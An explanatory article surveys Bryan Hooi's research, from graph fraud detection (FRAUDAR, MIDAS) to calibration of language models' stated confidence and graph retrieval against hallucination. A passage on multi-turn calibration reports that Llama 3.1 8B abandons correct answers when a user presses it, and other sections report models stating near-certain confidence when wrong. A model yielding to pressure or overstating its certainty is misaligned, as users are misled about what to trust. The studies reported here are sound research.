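# Bryan Hooi's research on language-model safety, robustness and trustworthy machine learning

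## Who is Bryan Hooi, and what did he work on before language models?

Bryan Hooi is an assistant professor of computer science at the National University of Singapore (NUS). His research group studies the reliability and safety of language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text and can then answer questions and follow instructions. His earlier work was on algorithms that find fraud and other anomalies in large datasets. The paper on one of these algorithms, FRAUDAR, won a best paper award in 2016, when he was a doctoral student.

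Hooi's early work is based on graphs, which are sets of nodes (people, products, bank accounts) joined by edges (reviews, follows, payments). In the later work, fine-tuning means further training of a model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A hallucination is an output stated as fact that is false or has no support in its source. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safety training should make it refuse.

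According to his National University of Singapore profile, *Bryan HOOI Kuen-Yew*, Hooi earned a bachelor's in mathematics and a master's in computer science from Stanford, both in 2014, and a doctorate in machine learning from Carnegie Mellon University in 2019. His doctoral adviser was Christos Faloutsos, who co-wrote most of the early fraud papers. The profile still lists graph algorithms and anomaly detection among his interests but not language models, though its one listed project is about hallucination in models that handle both images and text.

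Hooi's public statements are few and technical. His homepage, *Bryan Hooi*, describes the goal of his work as machine learning that is "more reliable" and useful in more kinds of practical settings. Hooi (2016) presented the fraud algorithm in a recorded conference talk, *FRAUDAR*. His Hugging Face profile, *Bryan Hooi*, lists papers but no public activity. Web and news searches turn up no interview, opinion piece or open letter in which he takes a position on the risks of AI, and a paper on jailbreaks is not evidence of such a position.

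### FRAUDAR: finding fake reviewers who try to look normal

Websites sell Twitter followers and product reviews by the thousand. Sellers use the same accounts for many customers, which creates an unusually dense region in the graph linking accounts to what they follow or review. Earlier detectors looked for these regions, but sellers could make the detectors less effective through camouflage, by having the fake accounts also follow celebrities or review well-liked products. Hijacked accounts are even harder to detect because their real owners' past activity makes them look legitimate.

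Hooi, Song and colleagues (2016) assumed in *FRAUDAR* that the opponent knows the entire graph and the detection method. This opponent can add edges from its fake accounts to anything, but it has a much harder time getting honest people to review its customers' products. The method exploits that difference.

FRAUDAR gives each group of users and products a suspiciousness score:

g(S) = f(S) / |S|

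The group's score is f(S) divided by |S|, where S is the group, |S| is its number of nodes, and f(S) is the total weight of the edges with both ends in the group. An analyst can also add node weights to f(S) for accounts that already look suspicious. If 10 fake accounts each review the same 10 products, and every edge has weight 1, the group has 100 edges and 20 nodes, so it scores 5. Dividing by the number of nodes rather than the number of possible edges gives larger groups a higher score when they are equally dense. For example, one user and the one product they reviewed also have every possible edge between them, but score only 0.5.

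If each fake account then adds 50 reviews of popular products outside the group, the score stays at 5, because none of the new edges has both ends inside the group. Hooi and colleagues proved that this holds for any scheme in which an edge's weight depends only on how many reviews the product has. It doesn't hold if the weight depends on how active the user is, because a fake account could then post hundreds of harmless reviews to lower the weight of its paid ones.

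Equal weights can also put an innocent product in the suspicious group. If all 10 fake accounts review the same bestseller, adding it to the group brings in 10 edges for one node, and the score rises to 110/21, or about 5.2. FRAUDAR therefore weights each edge by 1/log(d + 5), where d is the product's number of reviews. With natural logarithms, an edge to a product with 10 reviews weighs about 0.37, and the fraud group scores 1.85. An edge to a bestseller with 10,000 reviews weighs about 0.11. The bestseller stays out of the group because including it would lower the score to 1.81. The logarithm comes from text search, where it reduces the weight of common words. A steeper rule such as 1/d would discount popular products too much, since a product with a single review would then contribute as much in total as one with thousands.

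FRAUDAR then has to find the group with the highest score. Checking every group is impractical, because n nodes form 2ⁿ groups. Instead, the algorithm starts with the whole graph and repeatedly removes the node whose removal reduces the total edge weight least. It records the score at each step and returns the highest-scoring group it found. In the example with equal weights, a shopper with one review is removed early, because this reduces the total weight by only 1, while removing a fake account would reduce it by 10. When only the 20 suspicious nodes are left, the score is 5. Removing another leaves 90 edges over 19 nodes, a score of about 4.7, so the algorithm returns the group of 20. The running time grows almost in proportion to the number of edges.

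This shortcut can miss the best group, but the group it returns always scores at least half as much. If the best group scores g*, each of its nodes must have edges worth at least g* within the group, since dropping a lighter node would raise the score. Just before the algorithm first removes a member of that group, that node still has edges worth at least g*. It is the lightest node left, so every other remaining node has at least g* too. Adding up over the nodes counts each edge twice, so the remaining set scores at least g*/2, and the algorithm returns that set or a better one.

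FRAUDAR's score limits how much fraud can stay hidden. If it returns a score of 5, no group in the graph scores above 10. For a graph of TripAdvisor reviews, Hooi and colleagues calculated that 50 fake accounts serving between 100 and 1,000 products would have to fill less than 2% of the possible edges to escape detection, assuming that at least half of each customer's reviews are fake. The limit is looser when genuine users form dense groups of their own, because a sparser fraud ring can then go undetected.

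The group tested FRAUDAR by adding 200 fake users and 200 fraudulent products to an Amazon review graph of 2,000 users and 2,000 products. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged accounts that are fake) and recall (the share of fake accounts that get flagged). FRAUDAR scored above 0.95 in all four settings (no camouflage, random camouflage, camouflage aimed at popular products, and hijacked accounts), as long as the graph contained at least 4% of the possible edges between fake users and fraudulent products. SpokEn, an older method based on the graph's eigenvectors, reached 0.9 only without camouflage and at densities above 6%. FRAUDAR's results held up when honest users also reviewed the fraudulent products, a case that the camouflage proof does not cover.

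The real-world test used a Twitter graph from July 2009 with 41.7 million users and 1.47 billion follows. FRAUDAR returned a block of 4,031 followers and 4,313 accounts they followed. The block contained 68% of the possible follows from the first group to the second. Labellers judged a random sample of 250 of these accounts, mixed with 200 accounts from outside the block, without knowing which were which. They used only profiles and tweets, which the algorithm had not seen.

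| Accounts | Fraudulent, deleted or suspended |
|---|---|
| Followers in the block | 57% |
| Accounts they followed | 40% |
| Control group with similar follower counts | 25% |
| Random control group | 12% |

The block is clearly abnormal, but the percentages don't measure precision cleanly, because people also delete accounts for innocent reasons. Tweets advertising two follower-selling services are more direct evidence. They appeared in 41% of the sampled followers and 26% of the accounts followed, and almost never in the control groups. The abstract's claim that a majority of detected accounts had such tweets holds only if deleted, protected and suspended accounts are excluded, which raises the figures to 62% and 42%. Nobody knows how much fraud the algorithm missed, since no one has labelled the other 41 million users. *Carnegie Mellon Algorithm Uncovers Online Social Site Fraudsters*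 (Schaffhauser, 2016) quotes Faloutsos as saying, "We're not identifying anything criminal here," though he added that such fraud can undermine people's faith in online reviews.

### MIDAS: catching bursts as they happen

FRAUDAR needs the whole graph before it can start, which is too slow for detecting an attack on a computer network, where thousands of near-identical connections can arrive within a minute. *MIDAS* (Bhatia, Hooi and colleagues, 2019), which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2020, scores each edge as it arrives and uses a fixed amount of memory however long the stream runs. Siddharth Bhatia, the first author, was at NUS, where Hooi had by then set up his group.

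For each pair of nodes, MIDAS estimates the number of edges between them in the current time step (a) and since the stream began (s). Storing exact counts for every pair would take too much memory, so the algorithm uses a count-min sketch, a fixed-size table of counters in which several pairs can share a slot. This sharing can make the estimates too high but never too low.

If edges between a pair arrive at a steady average rate, then after t time steps about s/t of them should fall in the current step. MIDAS compares this expectation with the actual count by a chi-squared test, which divides the squared gap by the expected number, for the present step and for all past steps, and adds the two. The sum simplifies to:

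score = (a − s/t)² × t² / (s(t − 1))

If a pair has 20 edges over 10 time steps, 11 of them in the current step, the expected number for that step is 2 and the score is 9² × 100 / (20 × 9) = 45. The score would be 0 if only 2 of the 20 had arrived in the current step.

The test also gives a threshold: flagging only scores above about 7.9, after subtracting an allowance for the sketch's overcounting, keeps the chance of a false alarm on an edge below 1%. A score of 45 is far above that. The guarantee requires normal traffic to produce chi-squared scores, which is roughly true when edges arrive independently at a steady rate. Much ordinary traffic comes in bursts, which can push the false alarm rate above 1%.

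Bhatia and colleagues tested MIDAS on 4.5 million network connections from a DARPA intrusion-detection dataset. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen normal connection, which is 0.5 for guessing. MIDAS reached 0.91 in 0.13 seconds, while the competing method, SedanSpot, reached 0.64 in 84 seconds. MIDAS-R, a variant that also counts edges at each node and lets past activity fade gradually, reached 0.95. MIDAS was also faster on two datasets of tweets. The accuracy results are less certain because they come from one labelled dataset and one competitor, and 60% of the connections in that dataset are attacks, which are much rarer on real networks.

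Another weakness of the basic version is that it adds each burst to the running total it uses to judge the next one. In the example, if another 11 edges arrive in step 11, the total is 31 and the score drops to 26, even though the attack has not changed. If the first burst had been left out of the total, the second would score 51. The extended paper, *Real-Time Anomaly Detection in Edge Streams* (2020), introduced MIDAS-F, which filters out anomalous edges so that they do not distort the counts.

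Finding anomalies in sensor readings from a factory or water plant is a related problem, but the analyst has no graph to start from. In *Graph Neural Network-Based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series*, Deng and Hooi (2021) trained a neural network to learn which sensors move together, predict each reading from the related sensors, and flag large deviations. On data from two water-system test-beds with staged attacks, it reached F1 scores of 0.81 and 0.57, against 0.77 and 0.37 for the next best method. On the second, harder dataset, it missed about 60% of the anomalous time steps.

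### The turn to language models

Webis' *Bryan Hooi* lists his papers on web search and data mining from 2017 to 2023, which are largely about fraud, money laundering, anomalies in streams, and recommendation. His shift to language models is visible in ML Anthology's *Hooi, Bryan*, which has 95 entries for his machine-learning papers. Judging by their titles, none of the 10 entries for 2023 is about language models (including those that also handle images), compared with 8 of 19 for 2024, 16 of 25 for 2025, and all 4 so far for 2026. Some papers count twice, as a workshop and a conference version. The 2024 entries include G-Retriever, led by Xiaoxin He, which feeds a language model relevant parts of a graph. The 2025 entries include GuardReasoner, led by Yue Liu, which trains a separate model to label requests and replies as harmful or harmless.

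His papers at language-technology conferences followed a similar pattern. His ACL Anthology author page lists 3 papers for 2023, 2 for 2024, 19 for 2025 and 9 so far for 2026. One of the 2023 papers, led by Yiwei Wang, was already about ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues found that ChatGPT's choice from a list of labels depended on their order, and that it favoured labels near the top.

Hooi's role changed over the same years. He was first author of FRAUDAR, but ML Anthology lists no first-author papers by him after 2020. In computer science, the first author has usually done most of the work and the last author has supervised it. Hooi was last author on 13 of his 25 entries for 2025, and all 13 are about language models. He was a middle author on that year's graph, time-series and biology papers. Credit for the language-model work therefore belongs to the students and postdocs who led it, and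 to the group.

Some of the same people kept working on reliability when they moved to language models. Ailin Deng, who built the sensor detector, led a 2022 paper on making classifiers more trustworthy, and by 2024 was leading one on hallucination in models that describe images. Miao Xiong led a 2022 paper on knowing when to trust a classifier's output, and two years later studied whether language models can state how confident they are.

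## Can a language model tell how likely it is to be right?

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. Good calibration helps people decide which answers to check. A hallucination given with 30% confidence is less likely to mislead anyone than one given with 99%.

The usual measure is expected calibration error. Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. If a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence and gets six right, that bin has a gap of 30 points. If it also gives 30 answers at 70% and gets 21 right, the second bin has no gap, and the error over all 40 answers is 7.5 points.

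A model that is right 70% of the time and gives every answer 70% confidence has no calibration error, but its confidence scores don't help anyone find the wrong answers. Researchers therefore also measure failure prediction, which is how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. They use AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in the MIDAS tests. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

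### Overconfidence on unusual inputs

An average can also hide errors that differ between kinds of input. Xiong, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Proximity-Informed Calibration for Deep Neural Networks*, studied 504 image classifiers, which give each picture a label from a fixed list and a probability that the label is right. They measured how typical a picture is by its average distance, in the classifier's internal representation, from its ten nearest neighbours in a separate set of pictures. They then compared typical and unusual pictures whose labels the classifier gave about the same probability of being right.

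Most classifiers were less accurate on the unusual pictures, so the same level of confidence was a weaker sign that they were right. The difference was statistically significant for over 80% of the models, or 72% after a correction for multiple tests. Overfitting is a likely cause. In one analysis, accuracy on unusual pictures was about 32 percentage points lower for new pictures than for training pictures, compared with a gap of 0.6 points for typical pictures.

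Suppose a classifier gives every picture 70% confidence, and is right on 90% of typical pictures and 50% of unusual ones. If the two kinds are equally common, it is right 70% of the time overall, so its calibration error is zero. Measuring each kind separately shows that its confidence is 20 points too low on typical pictures and 20 points too high on unusual ones. In medicine, the unusual cases could be patients who have rare diseases or belong to groups that appear little in the training data.

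The correction, ProCal, uses both the original confidence and how typical the input is. One version groups held-out examples by these two values and shifts each score by half the gap between accuracy and confidence in its group. In the example, confidence would fall to 60% for unusual pictures and rise to 80% for typical ones. Shifting by only half the gap limits the error when a group has too few examples to measure its accuracy reliably. The other version, for continuous scores, estimates how common each combination of confidence and typicality is among right and wrong predictions, then applies Bayes' rule.

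On iNaturalist 2021, a set of species photos in which many classes have few examples, ProCal cut one classifier's calibration error from 4.9 points to 0.8. Temperature scaling, a standard method that rescales all scores by the same factor, cut the error to 2.0. ProCal also improved most results for text classifiers, but on a task of sorting questions by topic, adding it to isotonic regression, another standard method, raised the error from 0.6 points to 0.8. ProCal needs a fixed list of labels, so it can't be applied directly to a chatbot that writes free text.

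### Asking for a number

Language models assign probabilities to words, but these are a poor guide to whether a statement is true. Every word in the false sentence "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows" is likely given the words before it. Users of many commercial models also can't see these probabilities. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023), Xiong, Hu and colleagues therefore tested ways to estimate a model's confidence from its text alone. Their eight datasets covered arithmetic, common sense, law, business ethics and symbolic puzzles such as working out dates. The five models date from 2020 to 2023, so the results are a historical baseline.

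The simplest method was to ask the model for an answer and a confidence percentage. Models mostly gave figures between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, whether they were right or wrong.

| Model | Average calibration error (points) | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 52.0 | 0.51 |
| Vicuna | 46.1 | 0.53 |
| LLaMA 2 | 43.6 | 0.56 |
| GPT-3.5 | 37.7 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4 | 18.0 | 0.63 |

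Xiong and colleagues then tried four other prompts. They asked models to reason step by step before answering, to give a confidence for each step (multiplying these together), to list several guesses with a probability for each, or to judge the answer in a separate chat. No prompt was best in every case. The prompts generally lowered calibration error, but failure prediction stayed close to chance.

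Some of the improvement came from better answers rather than better confidence scores. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 got 93.6% of a set of school maths problems right and gave 100% confidence every time. Its calibration error was therefore only 6.4 points, even though its confidence scores couldn't be used to tell right answers from wrong ones.

Asking the same question several times worked better, because right answers tend to recur while wrong ones vary. With GPT-3.5, using the agreement among five answers as the confidence score raised average AUROC from 0.56 to 0.73 and cut calibration error from 25 points to 19. AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.93 on the maths problems but reached only 0.66 on professional law. Rewording the question gave an average AUROC of 0.69, and adding misleading hints to see whether the answer changed gave 0.70. All three methods need about five times as much computation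 as a single answer.

There are several ways to combine the samples. Suppose a model answers "12" three times, at 90%, 90% and 80% confidence, and "15" twice, at 80% and 60%. Simple agreement gives "12" a confidence of 3/5, or 60%. Weighting by stated confidence gives 260/400, or 65%. In a third method, Pair-Rank, the model lists several guesses each time, and only their order is used. If "12" ranks above "15" in four lists out of five, and there are no other guesses, Pair-Rank gives "12" 80% and "15" 20%.

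On GPT-4, Pair-Rank had an average calibration error of 6.9 points, against 12.0 for simple agreement. The 2.8-point figure that the paper highlights is for one dataset, about sports. The three methods were about equally good at failure prediction, with average AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.68. Weighting by confidence did best on five of the six datasets but had an AUROC of only 0.41 on the maths problems, which is worse than guessing.

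Later work suggests why judging an answer in a separate chat can help. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six newer models. The models gave an answer higher confidence when it appeared in their own turn of the conversation than when it appeared in a user's message, by an average of 16 to 27 points depending on how the researchers asked. Moving the answer to the user's message also reduced calibration error. However, the test covers all four options of each multiple-choice question, and three are always wrong, so anything that lowers confidence has an advantage.

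Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also compared each model before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Using the models' internal probabilities, they found that this training improved accuracy by 3.7 points but raised calibration error by 13 points.

### ConfTuner: fine-tuning for better confidence

If prompts have a limited effect, fine-tuning may do more. Fine-tuning is difficult because researchers can check whether an answer is right but don't know how confident the model should be in it. Earlier methods created a target confidence, for example from the agreement among many sampled answers. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a penalty that is lowest, on average, when the model's stated confidence equals its true chance of being right.

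This penalty is the Brier score, the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose 60% of a model's answers to some type of question are right. Stating 0.9 costs 0.01 when the answer is right and 0.81 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33. Stating 0.6 costs 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. If p is the chance of being right and c is the stated confidence, the average cost is:

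(c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term doesn't depend on c, so the penalty is lowest when c = p. Squaring is essential because, with the plain difference, the penalty would be 0.40 for stating 1.0 and 0.48 for stating 0.6, so training would reward false certainty.

A language model produces its confidence as text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and it assigns a probability to each possible token. ConfTuner takes the probabilities of the 101 numbers from 0 to 100 and averages the Brier penalty over them:

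loss = Σ qᵢ (y − i/100)²

Here qᵢ is the probability of stating i%, and y is the outcome. If the answer is wrong, and the model had a 70% chance of stating 90% and a 30% chance of stating 60%, the loss is 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.36, or about 0.68. Fine-tuning then shifts probability towards lower numbers. Li and colleagues proved that the average loss is lowest when all the probability is on the number closest to the true chance of being right, though the proof doesn't guarantee that training will reach that point.

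They fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require several steps of reasoning. This took four minutes on four graphics processors. Averages over four other datasets show how well the training carried over:

| Model | Calibration error before | After | AUROC before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.6 | 12.5 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.5 | 25.4 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
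| Ministral 8B | 38.0 | 21.0 | 0.52 | 0.65 |

The gains were uneven. Llama's error on trivia questions fell from 19 points to 4, but on StrategyQA, whose questions don't state the reasoning steps, it fell only from 14.7 to 13.9. Qwen's error on maths stayed at about 13 points.

The fine-tuned Llama also rated GPT-4o's answers, with a calibration error of 9.7 points compared with 16.4 for GPT-4o's own ratings. Its AUROC was only slightly higher, at 0.63 compared with 0.59. In another test, Li and colleagues sent Llama's least confident answers to GPT-4o for revision. For the same number of revisions, choosing answers by ConfTuner's scores rather than the original model's scores improved final accuracy on HotpotQA by up to 9.3%.

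### Stated confidence in 2026

The best recent models do well on a test designed to expose overconfidence. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares 15 commercial models on 200 new multiple-choice questions, which were kept private so that models could not train on them. The questions cover spatial puzzles, precise arithmetic, exact words from well-known books, and facts a model has no way of knowing, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day.

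Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best Brier score, 0.103. The one human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. The two models had calibration errors of 7 and 9 points, compared with 34 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, even though it was among the newest models tested. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released newer models.

Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and stating 25% each time. This comparison is harsh, because the Brier score also depends on accuracy, and a random guesser can easily state the right odds. A more useful baseline is the score each model would have got by stating its own overall accuracy every time. Claude Opus 4.6 got 76% right, so it would have scored 0.76 × 0.24 = 0.18. Its actual score is much better, so its confidence does distinguish right answers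 from wrong ones, though the unknowable questions make this easier. Gemini 2.5 Pro would have scored 0.21, the same as its actual score. Flash-Lite would have scored 0.25 instead of 0.37.

Smaller reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, still have the problem that the 2023 study found. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested three on maths problems, and fewer than 5% of responses had confidence below 50%. They then trained one of the models, Qwen3-8B, with reinforcement learning, which reinforces answers that earn a high reward. The reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty. Calibration error fell, but AUROC did not improve. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of problems than on an easier set, but its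 average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

The likely reason is that reinforcement learning can reward only the confidence values that a model tries. If the model nearly always states 95%, training provides little evidence about the reward for stating 40%. Wang and colleagues proved that the training signal for each value shrinks in proportion to its probability. The same formula applies to ConfTuner's loss because it is the same average penalty. But ConfTuner includes all 101 values at every step, so rare values get a weak signal instead of usually none. The comparison covers five reinforcement-learning methods but not ConfTuner, so it doesn't settle how well ConfTuner would work on reasoning models.

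Their solution, CalibSFT, first fine-tunes the model on examples with a wide range of confidence values. The target for each answer is halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the outcome, which counts as 100% for a right answer and 0% for a wrong one. If the model solves a question in 20 of 50 attempts, the target is 70% for right answers and 20% for wrong ones, so the average target over the 50 attempts is still 40%. Starting from the fine-tuned model improved calibration and failure prediction for all five methods.

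In most of these tests, the model states its confidence once and the user doesn't disagree. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, added a second message that pressed the model to change its answer. Llama 3.1 8B abandoned right answers far more often than it corrected wrong ones. On trivia questions, the calibration error of its stated confidence rose from 22 points to 42. A small extra network that estimates confidence from the model's internal state kept the error at about 2 points after the second message, but it requires access to that state.

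### Uncertainty of Thoughts: choosing what to ask next

When a model lacks the information to answer, it can ask for more. *Uncertainty of Thoughts* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for choosing useful questions, such as those a doctor asks a patient. The method starts from a list of possible answers, such as diseases, and measures uncertainty by how many are left rather than by the model's stated confidence.

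The value of a yes-or-no question is its expected information gain, the average reduction in uncertainty, in bits. If a share p of the remaining options would lead to a "yes", and all options are equally likely, the gain is:

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

With 16 options, a question that splits them 8 and 8 gives 1 bit of information, because either answer halves the list. Asking about one specific option splits them 1 and 15 and gives only about 0.34 bits on average. A "yes" would identify the right option, but 15 times out of 16 the answer is "no", which removes only one.

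At each turn, the language model proposes several questions and, for each question, sorts the remaining options by the answer they would lead to. It then proposes follow-up questions for both possible answers, looking up to three questions ahead. The algorithm adds up the gains along each branch, weights them by the probability of each answer, and picks the opening question with the highest expected total. Hu and colleagues also penalized uneven splits more than the formula does, but with GPT-3.5 this changed success rates by less than 3 points on every dataset.

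They tested the method on the game 20 Questions, medical diagnosis and technical troubleshooting, with GPT-4 playing the person who answers. Success rates with GPT-4 as the questioner were:

| Task | Known list: direct prompting | Known list: new method | No list: direct prompting | No list: new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Questions, 111 items | 50.5% | 71.2% | 48.6% | 55.3% |
| 20 Questions, 1,854 items | 30.5% | 37.5% | 16.5% | 28.0% |
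| Diagnosis, 5 diseases | 91.3% | 97.0% | 44.2% | 49.1% |
| Diagnosis, 15 disease types | 72.3% | 88.0% | 45.7% | 67.4% |
| Troubleshooting, 153 faults | 43.7% | 67.3% | 38.4% | 43.5% |

The average improvement of 38.1% that the abstract reports across five models is relative to the success rate of direct prompting. The average gain is about 11 percentage points. Some of it can be explained by a simpler rule, which is to look for questions that halve the options. GPT-4 solved 60.3% of the troubleshooting cases with a known list when Hu and colleagues gave it this rule and used a competing search method.

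Looking ahead takes many tokens. The full method used about 9,200, while a version that explores fewer branches used 4,700 and kept much of the benefit, solving 63.2% of the troubleshooting cases. With a similar number of tokens, the competing search method reached 86.7% on diagnosis, compared with 92.5% for the full method.

Giving the model a list of candidates can matter more than the method. On the five-disease task, GPT-4 reached 91.3% with the list and direct prompting, but only 49.1% with the new method and no list. Without a list, the model has to generate its own candidates, and if it misses the right one, narrowing down the others efficiently doesn't help.

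The experiments also treat every option as equally likely, although some diseases are far more common than others. Each answer removes options completely, even though a patient without a fever could still have Covid-19. Hu and colleagues suggest adjusting the probability of each option after every answer instead of removing options, but leave this to future work.

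## Does connecting a language model to outside facts stop it making things up?

Connecting a language model to outside facts reduces how much it invents but doesn't stop it. In one of the group's tests, web searches supported 82% of the statements in GPT-4o's answers, and 91% when the model received facts from a knowledge graph. A knowledge graph is a set of entities, such as people and countries, linked by stated facts about them.

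In the general method, called retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection for material relevant to the question and adds it to the model's prompt. Most systems search documents, but the group, with its background in graph mining, mainly searched graphs.

### G-Retriever: choosing which facts to show

*G-Retriever* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2024) answers questions about any graph whose nodes and edges carry text. Showing the model the whole graph rarely works. In WebQSP, a set of 4,737 questions about a large knowledge graph, the part of the graph around each question takes about 100,000 tokens to write out. Llama 2 got 61% of these questions right from the question alone, but only 41% when its prompt also included text from the graph.

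G-Retriever first builds an index by using a small language model to turn the text of every node and edge into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. It then turns the question into a vector too and finds the few nodes and edges whose vectors are closest. The closest node gets the most points, the next gets one fewer, and so on down to 1. Edges get points in the same way, and everything else gets 0.

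The system then looks for the connected part of the graph with the highest score:

score = points of its nodes and edges − (number of edges × cost per edge)

Suppose two relevant nodes are worth 4 and 3, and two edges join them through a third node worth nothing. If each edge subtracts 1, the whole group scores 4 + 3 − 2 = 5, while the better node alone scores 4, so the system keeps all three nodes and both edges. If each edge subtracted 2, the group would score 3, and the system would return only the better node. The linking node can be essential, as in a question about the ex-wife of Justin Bieber's father, where the father links Bieber to the ex-wife but the question doesn't name him.

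In the last step, the language model receives the chosen subgraph as a list of nodes and edges, along with a vector that summarizes its structure. In the basic version, training adjusts only the small network that produces this vector and leaves the language model unchanged.

Hooi and colleagues tested the system with the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, released in 2023, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. In ExplaGraphs, the model has to decide whether one argument supports or contradicts another. In SceneGraphs, it answers questions about the objects in a picture, using a description of the picture in graph form. Prompt tuning, one of the baselines, trains a few extra input vectors instead of the model.

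| Benchmark | Prompt tuning | G-Retriever | Fine-tuning | G-Retriever with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExplaGraphs | 57.6% | 85.2% | 85.4% | 87.1% |
| SceneGraphs | 63.4% | 81.3% | 78.6% | 86.8% |
| WebQSP | 48.3% | 70.5% | 66.0% | 73.8% |

Adding G-Retriever to ordinary fine-tuning raised scores by about 8 points on the two benchmarks with larger graphs. The gain on ExplaGraphs was under 2 points and did not come from retrieval, because those graphs have about five nodes each and the system gives the language model the whole graph.

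To measure hallucination, the researchers asked the models questions about scene graphs, had them cite the nodes and edges that supported their answers, and checked 100 responses by hand. In 62% of G-Retriever's responses, every cited node and edge existed in the graph, compared with 8% of the baseline's. The paper describes this as a 54% reduction in hallucination, but the share of responses citing something that didn't exist fell from 92% to 38%, which is a drop of 54 percentage points.

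The baseline was weak because it received only a vector summary of the graph and had to guess the nodes' names. He and colleagues say the full text would exceed the model's input limit, but the average scene graph takes 1,396 tokens and Llama 2 accepts 4,096. The inspection also checked only whether the cited items existed, not whether they supported the answer or whether the answer was right.

One of the paper's demonstrations contains a fabrication of this kind. When asked for an educational tour of Benjamin Franklin's inventions, the model wrote that Franklin "worked with Thomas Jefferson on the lightning rod". This is false, because Jefferson was a child when Franklin invented it. The graph in the prompt links Franklin to Jefferson and, separately, to the lightning rod, and the model combined these two real facts into a false one.

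G-Retriever's search rule is fixed, which He and colleagues call a limitation. *Towards a Learnable Retriever for Textual Graph Question Answering* (2026) addresses this with a retriever that can learn. Another approach has the language model write formal queries to the knowledge graph. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations with Knowledge Graphs* (2025) evaluates one such system, LinkQ, on a standard question set and with two cybersecurity experts. It concludes that LinkQ can make answers more trustworthy but needs better ways of querying to handle a wider range of questions.

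### FiDeLiS: checking each step

G-Retriever chooses all its facts before the model starts to answer. In *FiDeLiS*, Sui, He and colleagues (2024) instead had the model build a chain of facts one step at a time. To answer a test question about the form of government of the country that uses the Iranian rial, the model links the rial to Iran, and then Iran to "Islamic republic".

At each step, a search program proposes edges from the current node. It ranks them by how relevant they are to the question and how relevant the best next step after them would be. The language model picks from this list and keeps several promising chains at once. It then checks whether the new step follows from the earlier ones and whether the chain now answers the question. The search stops when a chain passes both checks.

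The second check prevents the model from continuing past the answer. On the rial question, a competing method called Think-on-Graph found the right forms of government, but then took one more step back to the country and answered "Iran". FiDeLiS stopped at the forms of government, though it gave only three of the five accepted answers.

With GPT-4 Turbo, FiDeLiS got 84.4% of WebQSP questions right, compared with 81.8% for Think-on-Graph and 72.1% for the same model reasoning step by step without a graph. These figures aren't comparable with G-Retriever's, because GPT-4 Turbo is a much stronger model than Llama 2. With GPT-3.5, removing the checks lowered FiDeLiS's accuracy from 79.3% to 74.1%. The full method called the language model about 11 times per question.

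FiDeLiS picks each step of its reasoning from a list of edges in the graph, so it can't cite a link that the graph doesn't contain. In an older method that lets a fine-tuned model write out the chain of steps, 33% of the steps were malformed or absent from the graph. However, FiDeLiS still relies on a language model to check the logic, and a chain that matches the graph can be wrong if the graph is wrong.

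### OKGQA: longer answers and corrupted facts

Short answers also make hallucination hard to measure, since a wrong name could come from a failed search or from the model making it up. *Can Knowledge Graphs Make Large Language Models More Trustworthy?* (Sui, He and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces OKGQA, a set of 850 questions that need paragraph-long answers, such as why Nixon chose to resign. A language model generated the questions from templates, and the facts came from DBpedia, a knowledge graph extracted from Wikipedia.

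Two automatic measures split each answer into single statements and report the share that outside sources support. FActScore checks the statements against Wikipedia, and SAFE uses Google searches. The results for GPT-4o were:

| Added to the question | Supported by Wikipedia (FActScore) | Supported by web search (SAFE) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55.3% | 82.5% |
| Instruction to reason step by step | 54.3% | 80.1% |
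| Wikipedia passages, with step-by-step reasoning | 69.5% | 87.4% |
| Separate facts from the graph | 72.5% | 89.2% |
| Chains of facts | 75.6% | 90.2% |
| Connected subgraph, chosen by G-Retriever's rule | 75.3% | 90.8% |

Reasoning alone didn't help, which suggests that the errors came from missing facts rather than too little reasoning. Smaller models also improved. With a subgraph, Llama 3.1 8B scored 86.1% on SAFE, above GPT-4o's 82.5% without one.

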